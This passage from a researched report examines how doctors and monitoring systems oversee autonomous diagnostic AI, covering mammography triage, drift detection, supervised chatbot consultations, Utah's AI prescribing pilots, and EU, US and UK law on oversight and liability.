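Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands has used ChestLink for years without letting it report alone. According to Oxipit, the software could clear 15% to 20% of about 20,000 X-rays in the hospital's tests, with a sensitivity of 99.9%. But the hospital believes the law requires a doctor to validate each result before anyone passes it on, and it has been working with lawyers and regulators on how to share responsibility. Leiden takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year, and each needs three or four minutes of a radiologist's time. Clearing 15% to 20% of them would save roughly 170 to 310 hours a year, which is useful but perhaps not enough to make a hospital rush an unresolved legal question.

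Breast screening has more to gain, because the AI could clear over half of the examinations, each of which has two readers. The programme also invites the same women back every two or three years, which gives it a chance to discover mistakes. Patients who have a chest X-ray are not usually invited back for another.

### What Vara's monitoring can notice quickly

Vara largely credits ATMON (Autonomous-Triage Monitoring) for the certificate and presents the system as the human oversight that the EU's AI Act will require. ATMON sets and monitors each site's operating point, the score below which the AI classifies a mammogram as normal. It also tracks the X-ray equipment, recall and cancer detection rates, the health of the computer system, and daily performance signals. Neither Muff's post nor the press release specifies how far any of these must move before a site returns to full radiologist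 reading.

This kind of monitoring matters because an operating point can become unsuitable. A company chooses it by testing the AI on old mammograms, and *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* explains that the choice is sound only as long as new mammograms resemble the old ones. When a clinic buys a new machine, they may not. Kelly and colleagues found that Google's AI flagged for recall 10.9% of women examined on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those examined on an older one. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, setting a separate threshold for each of three machines cut the number of mammograms the AI flagged by nearly a third.

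When Kelly and colleagues installed Google's AI at 12 London sites, without letting it affect any woman's care, they found within about two weeks that it flagged too many women for recall. They had based its threshold on mammograms from 2016. In 2023 the AI flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After the team raised the threshold, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

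A monitor can spot this kind of fault quickly because every mammogram counts toward both the recall rate and the share that the AI classifies as normal. At a site that screens 2,000 women a month, chance usually moves the share classified as normal by only a percentage point or so. A jump from 57% to 62% would therefore stand out within a month, before most of the harm was done.

Missed cancers are much harder to count. Screening found cancer in only 73 of the 9,266 women in the London deployment. Kelly and colleagues write that the results varied so much from week to week that monitoring the AI's accuracy closely would be difficult.

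### Six more missed cancers a year

Suppose a site screens 2,000 women a month and would find 12 cancers among them if radiologists read every mammogram. The AI wrongly clears 2% of those cancers, or about three a year. Then a change, perhaps in how staff position the breast or in the machine's image processing, causes the AI to clear 6%, or about nine a year. The share of mammograms it labels normal stays the same.

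The site's detection rate will hardly show this. The number of cancers found falls from about 141 a year to 135, while chance typically moves the yearly total up or down by about 12. The site would need 26 years of data, covering about 3,700 cancers, to have a four-in-five chance of noticing the fall with a one-in-twenty risk of a false alarm.

Counting missed cancers works better. Suppose the site somehow learned of each one immediately and raised an alarm at seven or more in a year. At the old rate of three a year, it would have a false alarm about one year in 35. At the new rate of nine, it would still fail to raise the alarm about one year in four. An alarm set at five missed cancers in six months would fail to detect the new rate more than half the time.

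In reality, the site learns of the AI's mistakes late. A woman whose cancer the AI missed in January may find a lump in the autumn of the following year, or the programme may find the cancer at her next screening, so each month's mistakes come to light over the next two or three years. They are also mixed with other interval cancers. At the rate in MASAI's comparison group, 24,000 women screened in a year would have about 42 interval cancers even with two human readers, and most of these would probably not have been visible on the mammogram. To pick out the AI's mistakes, someone has to trace each woman's earlier result, and a radiologist has to judge from the old images whether the cancer was visible.

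A more sensitive alarm would detect real changes sooner but raise more false alarms, a trade-off that any monitoring method faces. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) evaluates a method called CUSUM, which keeps a running total of small departures from the expected result, by how often it raises a false alarm and how long it takes to detect a real change. With nine missed cancers a year, any method has little information to work with.

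Faults that affect every site at once are much easier to detect. If all the examinations that run on Vara's software each month were part of autonomous triage, they would include about 1,500 cancers. A fall in detection that would take one site 26 years to notice would be visible in the combined figures within three months. Running a new version of the software on stored mammograms with known cancers could catch a bad update even sooner, before it affected any patient. With 500 of these mammograms, a rise in the miss rate from 2% to 6% would mean 30 misses instead of 10. The Norwegian comparison of Transpara's versions worked this way and found an improvement. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%.

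Stored mammograms can't reveal a fault in a clinic's new X-ray machine, though, because they came from other machines. The safest course is probably for radiologists to resume reading every mammogram for a while whenever a site changes its equipment, without waiting for an alarm. Two months of this would cover about 24 cancers, which is too few to detect a miss rate of 6% reliably but enough to expose a serious failure.

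Muff compares autonomous triage to an autopilot, with radiologists taking back control when ATMON prompts them to. But a pilot is already in the cockpit, whereas a screening site that has stopped reading 57% of its mammograms may no longer employ enough radiologists to resume full reading. For a site screening 2,000 women a month, double reading would require about 1,700 readings under autonomous triage and 4,000 after a return to full reading. If the site had also moved to a single reader for the remaining mammograms, returning to double reading of every mammogram would more than quadruple the work. A programme that relies on this fallback needs to know in advance who will do the extra readings, or women will have to wait for their results.

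## Online consultations supervised by a doctor at a distance

A radiologist who checks an AI's work on a mammogram sees the same image the AI analyzed. In an online consultation, the AI also chooses which questions to ask the patient, so the evidence the doctor reviews depends on what it asked. A doctor elsewhere reads the conversation later and approves, changes or rejects the AI's conclusions. She can do this whenever she has time, which is the main attraction for health services that are short of doctors.

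### Google's acted consultations

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test of this arrangement, using g-AMIE, a version of Google's experimental medical chatbot AMIE. g-AMIE asks patients about their symptoms and medical history but must not give individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a suggestion of tests or treatment for that patient. A second AI program checks each reply for such advice before the patient receives it, and rewrites the reply if necessary.

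When g-AMIE has enough information, it ends the conversation, writes a clinical note with possible diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. The supervising doctor sees the note and message beside the full transcript and can edit both before either sending the message or asking for a follow-up consultation. The patient hears no diagnosis until the doctor has decided.

Actors playing patients went through each of 60 scenarios three times, chatting once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (clinicians who often work under a doctor's supervision in the United States). The human interviewers had to follow the same rules as g-AMIE. More experienced doctors then reviewed each case without knowing who had done the interview.

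| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct diagnosis first on the list | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Supervising doctor sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |

An AI program graded the diagnoses in the second row, but independent doctors also rated g-AMIE's diagnoses highest. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison puts the humans at a disadvantage. Doctors don't normally interview patients by text without giving their opinions, and these doctors had no training in it.

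The supervising doctors helped less than one might hope. Their edits improved g-AMIE's diagnosis in four of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. They helped the human interviewers more often, improving the diagnosis in 12 scenarios for the early-career doctors and ten for the others. The edits did improve g-AMIE's follow-up plans, and the supervising doctors were good at correcting details that g-AMIE had invented or misreported. But independent doctors thought the message had not received the right edits in 43% of g-AMIE's cases. Some of this is probably ordinary disagreement between doctors.

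The researchers didn't plant any errors, so the study can't show how often a supervising doctor would stop a dangerous one. The Lahore trials, in which doctors often accepted a chatbot's planted mistakes, give some reason for concern. Actors are also easier than patients, because they work from a script with a known answer and aren't harmed if the doctor sends the wrong message.

### Real patients in Boston

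Google later tested AMIE on real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment in Boston. This version was allowed to tell patients about possible diagnoses, but a doctor watched every conversation live and could stop it.

The doctors watching never had to stop a conversation, but they stepped in three times, once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had the date of an operation wrong. A doctor reading the transcript the next day could still have corrected the date. But she would have had to contact the patient to rule out an emergency, and if there had been one, she might have been too late.

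The researchers looked up the final diagnosis in 98 patients' records eight weeks later. It was first on AMIE's list for 56% of them and somewhere on the list for 90%. The 56% isn't strictly comparable with the 82% for actors, because the system and the grading were different, but the gap suggests real patients are harder to diagnose. Independent doctors who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses about as highly as those of the clinicians who saw the patients. The clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

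These patients were easier than average in some ways. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant women, people with mental health complaints and anyone without a computer. Two people had excluded problems that emerged only during the chat, because they had booked the appointment for something other than what they wanted to discuss. An AI that stuck to the booked complaint would have missed this, and so would a doctor who read only its summary.

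In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, clinicians said they had not had a chance to read the conversation before the appointment. Research staff had to email the transcripts, so a better computer system might fix much of this. The unread transcripts did little harm in Boston, where the patient was about to see a clinician anyway. If the delayed review is the patient's only contact with a doctor, an unread transcript means the patient either waits or has no supervision.

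### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah signs temporary agreements that let companies test AI services its licensing rules would otherwise forbid. The first medical pilot, in January 2026, was for Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. The AI may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

Under the proposal in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a patient seeking a renewal proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The AI compares this with her most recent prescription in Surescripts, a prescription database. It then asks how well the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If the answers fit the guidelines, it recommends a renewal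 of up to 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes how clinicians review prescription renewals in Doctronic's AI pilot in Utah. In the first phase, a doctor must approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, a clinician reviews each renewal soon afterwards, and in the third, clinicians check a random sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes the second phase as a check of only 10% of cases. Seven months after its launch, the pilot was still in its first phase.

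It is also unclear how much evidence the first phase has to produce. The proposal requires advance approval for the first 250 patients, while Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, describes the requirement as covering the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Reviewing 250 renewals in each class would be a much better test, because if 250 patients each renewed one prescription, the doctors would see an average of one or two renewals of each drug.

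Over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91% of these recommendations. For the other 9%, they asked for more information. A second doctor reviewed those cases and usually thought the request unnecessary, so at least one doctor supported the AI 97% of the time. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Doc in a Box* (2026) calls the results "very reasonable". But the 97% figure is generous, because the second doctor reviewed only cases where the first had disagreed with the AI. A second opinion on the approved cases could only have lowered the agreement.

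For every 1,000 requests, these figures imply 720 recommended renewals. The first doctor would question about 65 of them, and for about 22, neither doctor would approve the renewal without more information. Once doctors no longer approve renewals in advance, all 720 go straight to the pharmacy.

Most of those 22 patients would probably come to no harm. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the worst disagreements as "minor-to-moderate risk". The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the state's medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. The published ratings came from the company's own doctors, but the slides also report that the state had begun an independent evaluation.

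The AI sent the other 28% of cases to a doctor, and doctors considered 31% of these referrals overcautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would save some patients an unnecessary appointment. But the agreement rates come from the more cautious version, so doctors would need to check the newly approved kinds of case before anyone relied on those rates for the tuned version.

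In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter objecting to the pilot and asking the state to suspend it immediately. They had learned about it only after the state made the agreement. The state refused the next day, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. This is a good answer for the first phase, but it doesn't apply to the later ones. The American College of Physicians opposes letting an AI approve renewals without a doctor's review at the time, partly because a patient's request for more pills can be when someone notices that the patient is getting worse.

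Waiting for a doctor has risks too, since a patient may run out of medicine. Doctronic justifies its service largely by this risk, but after three months the state did not yet have robust evidence of a benefit.

### Acne prescriptions from Nolla Health

In October 2026, Utah went further and let an AI start a treatment. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Nolla Health's software evaluates a patient's symptoms and recommends a medicine without an in-person visit. It can choose only from a short list of topical acne treatments. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives the company 12 months from the day it makes the service available.

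*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages in which the doctor's role shrinks. The last column of the table shows how common serious errors could still be if the doctor had found none by the end of the stage. One such error would be prescribing acne cream for a rash that is something more dangerous.

| Patients | What the doctor does | Serious error rate still possible |
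|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it | Up to about 3% |
| 101st to 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards | Up to about 0.6%, counting all 500 |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

These limits come from the rule that if no errors occur in a number of cases, the true error rate is probably below three divided by that number. An AI with a 3% error rate would still get through 100 patients without an error about one time in 20. The first stage would therefore almost certainly reveal an AI that is wrong for one patient in ten, but an AI that is wrong for one in 100 would have a 37% chance of completing it without an error.

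Even a 0.6% rate of serious errors would mean 60 among 10,000 patients. The upper limit on the possible error rate is also higher for smaller groups. If 50 of the first 500 patients had dark skin and none of them experienced a serious error, the rate for such patients could still be as high as about 6%.

The calculation assumes that the doctor recognises every serious error. If she notices only half of them, the limits double to about 6% and 1.2%. It also assumes that the AI stays the same. In Boston, the researchers switched AMIE to a faster model after 50 conversations because the first was too slow, so the 100 conversations tested two systems. If Nolla made a similar change after its 400th patient, only the last 100 reviews would apply directly to the new version.

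### Approval beforehand and review afterwards

A doctor who approves a prescription in advance can stop a mistake before it reaches the patient, but one who reviews it afterwards can only detect the mistake and try to limit the damage. Suppose Nolla's AI makes a serious error for one patient in 100, and the doctor recognises every error. She would prevent about one error among the first 100 patients, whose prescriptions she approves in advance. Among the next 400, whose prescriptions she reviews afterwards, about four people would get the wrong prescription before she saw it.

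How much a delay in review matters depends on its length and on the treatment. A doctor who reviews an acne prescription the same evening may reach the patient before treatment starts. With a drug for blood pressure or depression, a few wrong doses could matter more. A rule requiring a doctor to review each case within a day would therefore be more useful than one requiring review by the end of the month, though both would produce the same review statistics.

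A weekly sample protects only the few patients in it, and is mainly a way to monitor performance. If the service has 200 patients a week and 1% of them get a seriously wrong prescription, two patients are affected each week. A doctor who checks 20 patients a week would see at least one of these errors in fewer than one week in five. She would need about 15 weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing one, and by then about 30 patients would have been affected.

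Sampling works much better for large, sudden faults. If a software update raised the error rate to 10%, the doctor would have an 88% chance of seeing an error in the first week. But the sample has to grow with the service. If she still checked only 20 patients a week out of 2,000, she would need the same 15 weeks to notice the 1% error rate, and about 300 patients would have received the wrong prescription by then.

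### What the remote doctor cannot see or ask

The supervising doctor depends on the AI to ask the right questions. In Google's acted consultations, g-AMIE covered 64% of the warning signs that the scenario writers considered important, more than either human group. An attentive doctor may notice that a question is missing, but the transcript won't contain the answer. Several doctors in the study wanted to call the patient, order tests or arrange emergency care, but the software only let them send the message or request a follow-up.

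A remote doctor also can't feel a lump or listen to a chest, and may not have the patient's medical record. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether Doctronic's renewals should require access to the record held by the patient's usual provider. The state's slides list improved record requirements among the changes to the pilot. Access to the record would help most when the patient has forgotten something, such as an abnormal blood test. Without it, the AI and the doctor both rely on the patient's memory, so the doctor wouldn't find the omission by reviewing the conversation.

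When Doctronic's reviewers had doubts, they asked for more information. Asking is useful before a doctor renews a prescription, even if colleagues often find it unnecessary. Once the prescription has been sent, asking means phoning a patient who may already have the pills.

### How many patients one doctor can supervise

Live supervision saves almost no doctors' time. In Boston, one doctor watched one patient's conversation at a time. Mo, a chatbot from the French health company Alan, requires slightly less attention, but Vedadi and colleagues report that a general practitioner must still rate each reply within 15 minutes.

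Reviewing g-AMIE's cases after the interview took about 60% of the time that doctors in an earlier study had needed for full consultations by text, so a doctor could handle five patients in the time previously needed for three. The gain is modest and may not last through a whole day of reviewing. The doctors found editing mentally demanding, and g-AMIE's notes took longer to review than the human interviewers' because they were wordier.

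Most of the saving in doctors' time comes from conversations that no doctor reads. A doctor who reviewed only one in ten, at the same speed, could supervise about 17 times as many patients as she could see herself. Doctors would still have to handle the cases that the AI declined. At Doctronic's rates, 1,000 requests would lead to about 280 referrals to a doctor and, if she sampled a tenth of the renewals, 72 reviews, so most of her work would be ordinary medicine rather than supervision.

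These services also charge too little to pay for much of a doctor's attention to each patient. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal, according to Dinsmore, about a tenth of the $39 that its proposal lists for a video visit with a doctor. Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month. The demand for supervisors may also grow quickly. Utah had four pilots by October 2026, which *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists as Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI. In its slides, the state asks the medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals.

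Nobody has published how many of these reviews a doctor can do in a day before she begins to miss errors. The approval rates of 93% for g-AMIE and 91% for Doctronic don't show this, since even a careless reviewer can agree with an AI most of the time. A company could test its doctors by adding a few invented cases with known errors to their queue, much as Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe did with mammograms. Review times would also help, since a 91% approval rate would be much more reassuring if the doctors had spent three minutes on each case than if they had spent ten seconds. Doctronic's monthly reports to the state must include how often doctors agree with the AI, but its agreement with the state doesn't specifically require review times. The state could ask for them, since the agreement allows it to request any other relevant information.

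## What the law asks of the human reviewer, and who is liable

Utah wrote its stages of review into agreements with individual companies, but most doctors who review diagnostic AI work under general laws on products, personal data and negligence. Few of these laws specify what a review must involve, though they determine whether a hospital may do without a reviewer and who has to pay when the reviewer and the AI both miss a cancer.

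### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts strict duties on high-risk AI systems. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that an AI medical device is high-risk under the Act if an independent certification body has to assess it. That covers most diagnostic AI, including DERM and Vara's software.

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the Act's human oversight rules, which require makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Makers must enable those people to understand a system's limits, monitor it, interpret and override its results, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

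The AI Act is unusual among laws in naming a particular cognitive bias, but it aims only to make reviewers aware of it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether awareness is enough. They argue that the bias also depends on software design and working conditions, and that the Act's focus on makers doesn't deal adequately with these causes. The Lahore trial supports their doubt about awareness, since planted errors misled even doctors who had taken a course on AI.

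The European Commission's *Article 26* lists hospitals' own duties. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a risk, and report serious incidents. The requirement for support may be the most useful to an overworked reviewer, because a hospital that allows her ten seconds per image can hardly claim to support her. But the Act sets no minimum time per case or maximum caseload.

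Hospitals must also keep the system's automatic logs for an appropriate period of at least six months. Six months would be much too short for breast screening, where missed cancers are discovered over two or three years.

### A human on the loop under Article 14

Vara presents its monitoring system as the human oversight that the Act will require, and the wording of Article 14 gives the company a reasonable case. Oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but the article does not require a person to approve each result of a medical device. EU legislators specified individual checks where they wanted them, as they did for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The user of such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

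Vara's main difficulty is that overseers must be able to disregard or reverse a result "in any particular situation". A radiologist who never opens a cleared mammogram can't judge whether to reverse its result. The article qualifies this with "as appropriate and proportionate", so a regulator might accept a system that lets staff open any cleared case, change the result and halt the software. A system that showed them only monthly totals would be harder to defend.

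Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025) read the Act more strictly in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, concluding that clinical decision support can't function fully autonomously and that physicians must oversee it. The Act requires human overseers, but it doesn't require them to be physicians or to look at every case.

Article 14 therefore probably permits a human on the loop, though no court has tested this. Other rules, such as national screening guidelines, laws on medical practice and data protection law, can still require individual review. The hospital in Leiden believes a doctor must validate every ChestLink result, but that duty would have to come from one of these other rules.

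### A deadline in 2028 and a second attempt to change the rules

None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. They were due to start in August 2027, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date to 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Many products may be exempt for longer under a grace period for systems already on the market, described in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. In general, the exemption lasts until the maker significantly changes the system's design, although systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline. Makers update diagnostic AI often, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

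The European Parliament and the industry had wanted device law alone to cover AI requirements for medical devices. Health Action International objected in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that devices would keep the label "high-risk" without the obligations that go with it. The final law kept medical devices under both the AI Act and device law, but the Commission may limit AI Act duties where device law already has equivalent ones. Human oversight should be among the hardest duties to remove this way, because the EU's device regulation doesn't specifically require it.

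A separate reform of device law could still change this. In December 2025, the Commission proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI and applying the AI Act only to a limited extent. Several governments supported this, and some wanted powers to set requirements specific to AI, according to a June progress report, the Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). EU governments agreed a negotiating position in December 2026 that includes streamlined rules for AI devices, according to The Brussels Times' *EU takes major step on medical device rules, shifting recertification focus* (2026). If the final law limits the AI Act without adding an oversight rule to device law, makers' duty to design for human oversight could be removed before it ever applies.

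### Article 22 of the GDPR

EU data protection law may be a bigger obstacle than the AI Act to letting AI clear patients without human review. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Discharging a woman from an urgent cancer pathway probably has such an effect, since European data protection authorities list decisions about access to health services as an example.

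Having a human on the loop doesn't exempt a system from the rule, because someone who watches a site's recall rate takes no part in the decision about an individual woman. A token review may not be enough either, because the authorities' guidelines require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. In its 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a computed score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Similar reasoning could apply to a dermatologist who approves every benign label without opening a picture.

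Article 22 has exceptions, but for decisions based on health data, a hospital generally needs the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, with safeguards for her rights in either case. A screening programme could ask each woman for consent and have a radiologist read the mammograms of those who refuse. The EU was still negotiating amendments to the GDPR in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

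### What the FDA expects a doctor to be able to check

In the United States, a doctor's ability to check software can determine whether the FDA regulates it. Under a 2016 law, software that advises health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance revised in January, interprets these criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines. It must support a professional's decision rather than direct it. And it must let her independently review the basis of its advice, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

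Image-reading AI fails the first criterion, however well it explains its results. The FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses an image of a skin lesion to identify whether it is malignant. But if a radiologist reads a scan and software turns her written findings into a report with a suggested diagnosis, the agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules, provided the software meets the other conditions. Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* quotes the researcher Bill Lotter, who expects little effect on traditional radiology AI because it analyses the scan itself and so remains subject to those rules.

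To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language what information the software uses, how they developed and tested it, and on which patients. The software should also flag missing or unexpected patient data. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends follow-up options after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the radiologist's report. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but the FDA still considers it a device because the doctor can't tell which information it used or what most influenced its advice.

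The FDA also considers automation bias, which it says increases when a doctor has to act urgently. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails the fourth criterion. According to the National Law Review, the 2026 revision added time pressure and the level of automation to the agency's discussion of whether a doctor can review the advice independently.

The fourth criterion helps determine whether a company must satisfy the FDA before selling its software. It does not require doctors to check anything. Software that meets all four criteria can reach doctors without the FDA examining its accuracy, on the theory that an informed doctor can judge the advice herself. The Lahore trials, which also used written advice, give reason to doubt that theory.

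Nor does the FDA require a clinician to review every result of a regulated device. It authorised IDx-DR to give its result without one.

### How Texas softened its duty to review

State law can add a duty to review. Since September 2025, Texas Senate Bill 1188 has allowed health professionals to use AI for diagnosis if they act within their licence, no other law prohibits the use, and they review all records created with AI in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also tell patients that they use AI. Those who don't comply risk fines and suspension of their licence, according to TMLT's *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*.

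The first version was stricter and would have required professionals to review everything they obtained through AI and ensure it was accurate for the patient before entering it in the record. A House committee's version still required them to ensure the data were accurate. An amendment then replaced this duty with review under the medical board's record standards.

This change matters to a family doctor who uses an autonomous eye test. She can't ensure that the result is accurate, because she can't interpret a retinal image. Under the final law, she can probably comply by checking that the report is complete, belongs to the right patient and fits her other notes. This makes the law workable, but these checks would rarely reveal that the software had missed the disease.

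### The United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply in Great Britain, and no general UK law requires a clinician to check every result of a diagnostic AI. Hospitals there can therefore let DERM discharge patients by itself. For X-rays, however, the UK's rules on medical radiation require hospitals to ensure that someone records a clinical evaluation of each exposure. Radiologists generally take "someone" to mean a trained person, which would make it harder to let AI read mammograms alone than photographs of moles.

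The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the country's version of Article 22 for many automated decisions but kept tighter conditions for those based on health data. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it, so in the UK too, a signature alone may not count as human review.

In September 2025 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which regulates medical devices, announced a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care. The commission's call for evidence, which closed in early 2026, included the question of how to divide responsibility among companies, health care organisations and individual clinicians.

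### One melanoma and four possible defendants

Oversight rules are meant to prevent harm, and liability law determines who pays when harm occurs anyway. Giorgetti and colleagues explain that medical liability usually depends on fault. A doctor is liable if her care fell below the accepted standard and this harmed the patient.

Suppose the woman with the changing mole has a melanoma, but a dermatologist decides against a biopsy. A year later the cancer has spread.

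If the AI had labelled the mole benign and the dermatologist had agreed, the main issue would be whether a competent dermatologist would have taken a biopsy. If the mole looked plainly suspicious, the AI's label would be a poor defence. If it would have looked harmless to most dermatologists, she may have met the standard of care even though she was wrong. The patient would also have to show that an earlier biopsy would have changed the outcome.

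If the AI had flagged the melanoma and the dermatologist had overruled it, the legal standard would be the same, but the patient's lawyer would have a dated record that the software was right. That record can make a reasonable decision look careless. In the earlier example of 1,000 referrals, five out of six flagged moles were harmless. A good dermatologist therefore has to overrule the AI often, but the court would hear only about the time the AI was right.

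The opposite mistake is much less risky for the doctor. If she follows a false alarm and removes a harmless mole, the patient is usually left with only a small scar and has little reason to sue. Her safest policy is therefore to biopsy any mole that she finds suspicious or the AI flags. Some of the Munich radiologists said they might do much the same with follow-up scans.

The hospital may be liable for its employees' negligence and also for its own, for example if it gave the dermatologist too many cases to review properly. In the NHS, patients normally bring such claims against the hospital trust, and a state-run scheme pays the compensation. The dermatologist may still face a professional investigation.

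A claim against the maker would depend largely on product liability law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software. The patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. One missed melanoma doesn't show that the software was defective, because if the maker promised a sensitivity of 95%, doctors should expect it to miss one cancer in 20. In the United States, makers of medical products can often argue that they owed their warnings to the doctor rather than directly to the patient, which puts more of the responsibility on the doctor. The maker of IDx-DR has gone beyond its ordinary legal duties by accepting liability for its software's performance.

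If DERM had discharged the woman without a second read, a court would have no dermatologist's decision to judge. She would have to show that the hospital was wrong to use the software in that way, that staff had photographed the mole badly or should have excluded it, or that the software was defective. A patient whose mole was among the 5% that the software was expected to miss might be unable to win a claim against anyone.

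### Mock jurors and the finding that the AI had flagged

An experiment with mock jurors suggests that ignoring an AI result counts against a radiologist. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues had 1,334 American adults read about a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used an AI and whether the AI had found the problem. The table gives the share of participants who thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, which the researchers treated as siding with the patient.

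| | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI flagged it | 73% | 79% |

When the AI had flagged the finding, the share siding with the patient was 17 percentage points higher for the bleed and 14 points higher for the cancer than when no AI was used. An AI that agreed with the radiologist gave her little protection, since the reductions in that share were small and not statistically significant. Once a radiologist has missed something, the AI is therefore mostly a legal risk to her, though it may also prevent some misses.

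Participants who were also told that half of the AI's alerts were false were less likely to side with the patient. That information would matter in the melanoma case, where an even higher proportion of alerts are false. If a hospital wants its doctors to overrule the AI when they should, it could record the AI's false alarm rate and have the figure ready for court.

The participants read a short description alone and answered a question. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other, which could weaken or strengthen the effect. The results also provide little evidence about countries such as England or Germany, where judges decide negligence claims.

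*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an earlier experiment on treatment advice with 2,000 American adults. It found that doctors could reduce their risk of liability by accepting an AI's advice when it recommended standard care, but rejecting advice to depart from standard care did not protect them in the same way. Both experiments suggest that the law may encourage doctors to defer to AI, which warnings about automation bias are meant to prevent.

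### Responsibility without the power to prevent errors

Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks regulators leave too much to the individual clinician. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2026) describes three levels of control: national bodies such as the FDA, the hospital that uses the software, and the clinician treating the patient. He argues that empirical research shows that clinicians are poorly prepared for their share of this control.

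The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises Price's reasons. Many clinicians know little about how AI fails, and those in poorly funded clinics have the least time to look for errors. These clinics are also the least able to test software themselves, so they rely most on the clinician's check, even though it is probably weakest there. Some faults are also hard to see in a single case. Price cites a pneumonia algorithm that worked well in the hospital where its developers built it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of the building's environment instead of the patients' symptoms. A doctor couldn't be expected to discover this from one X-ray.

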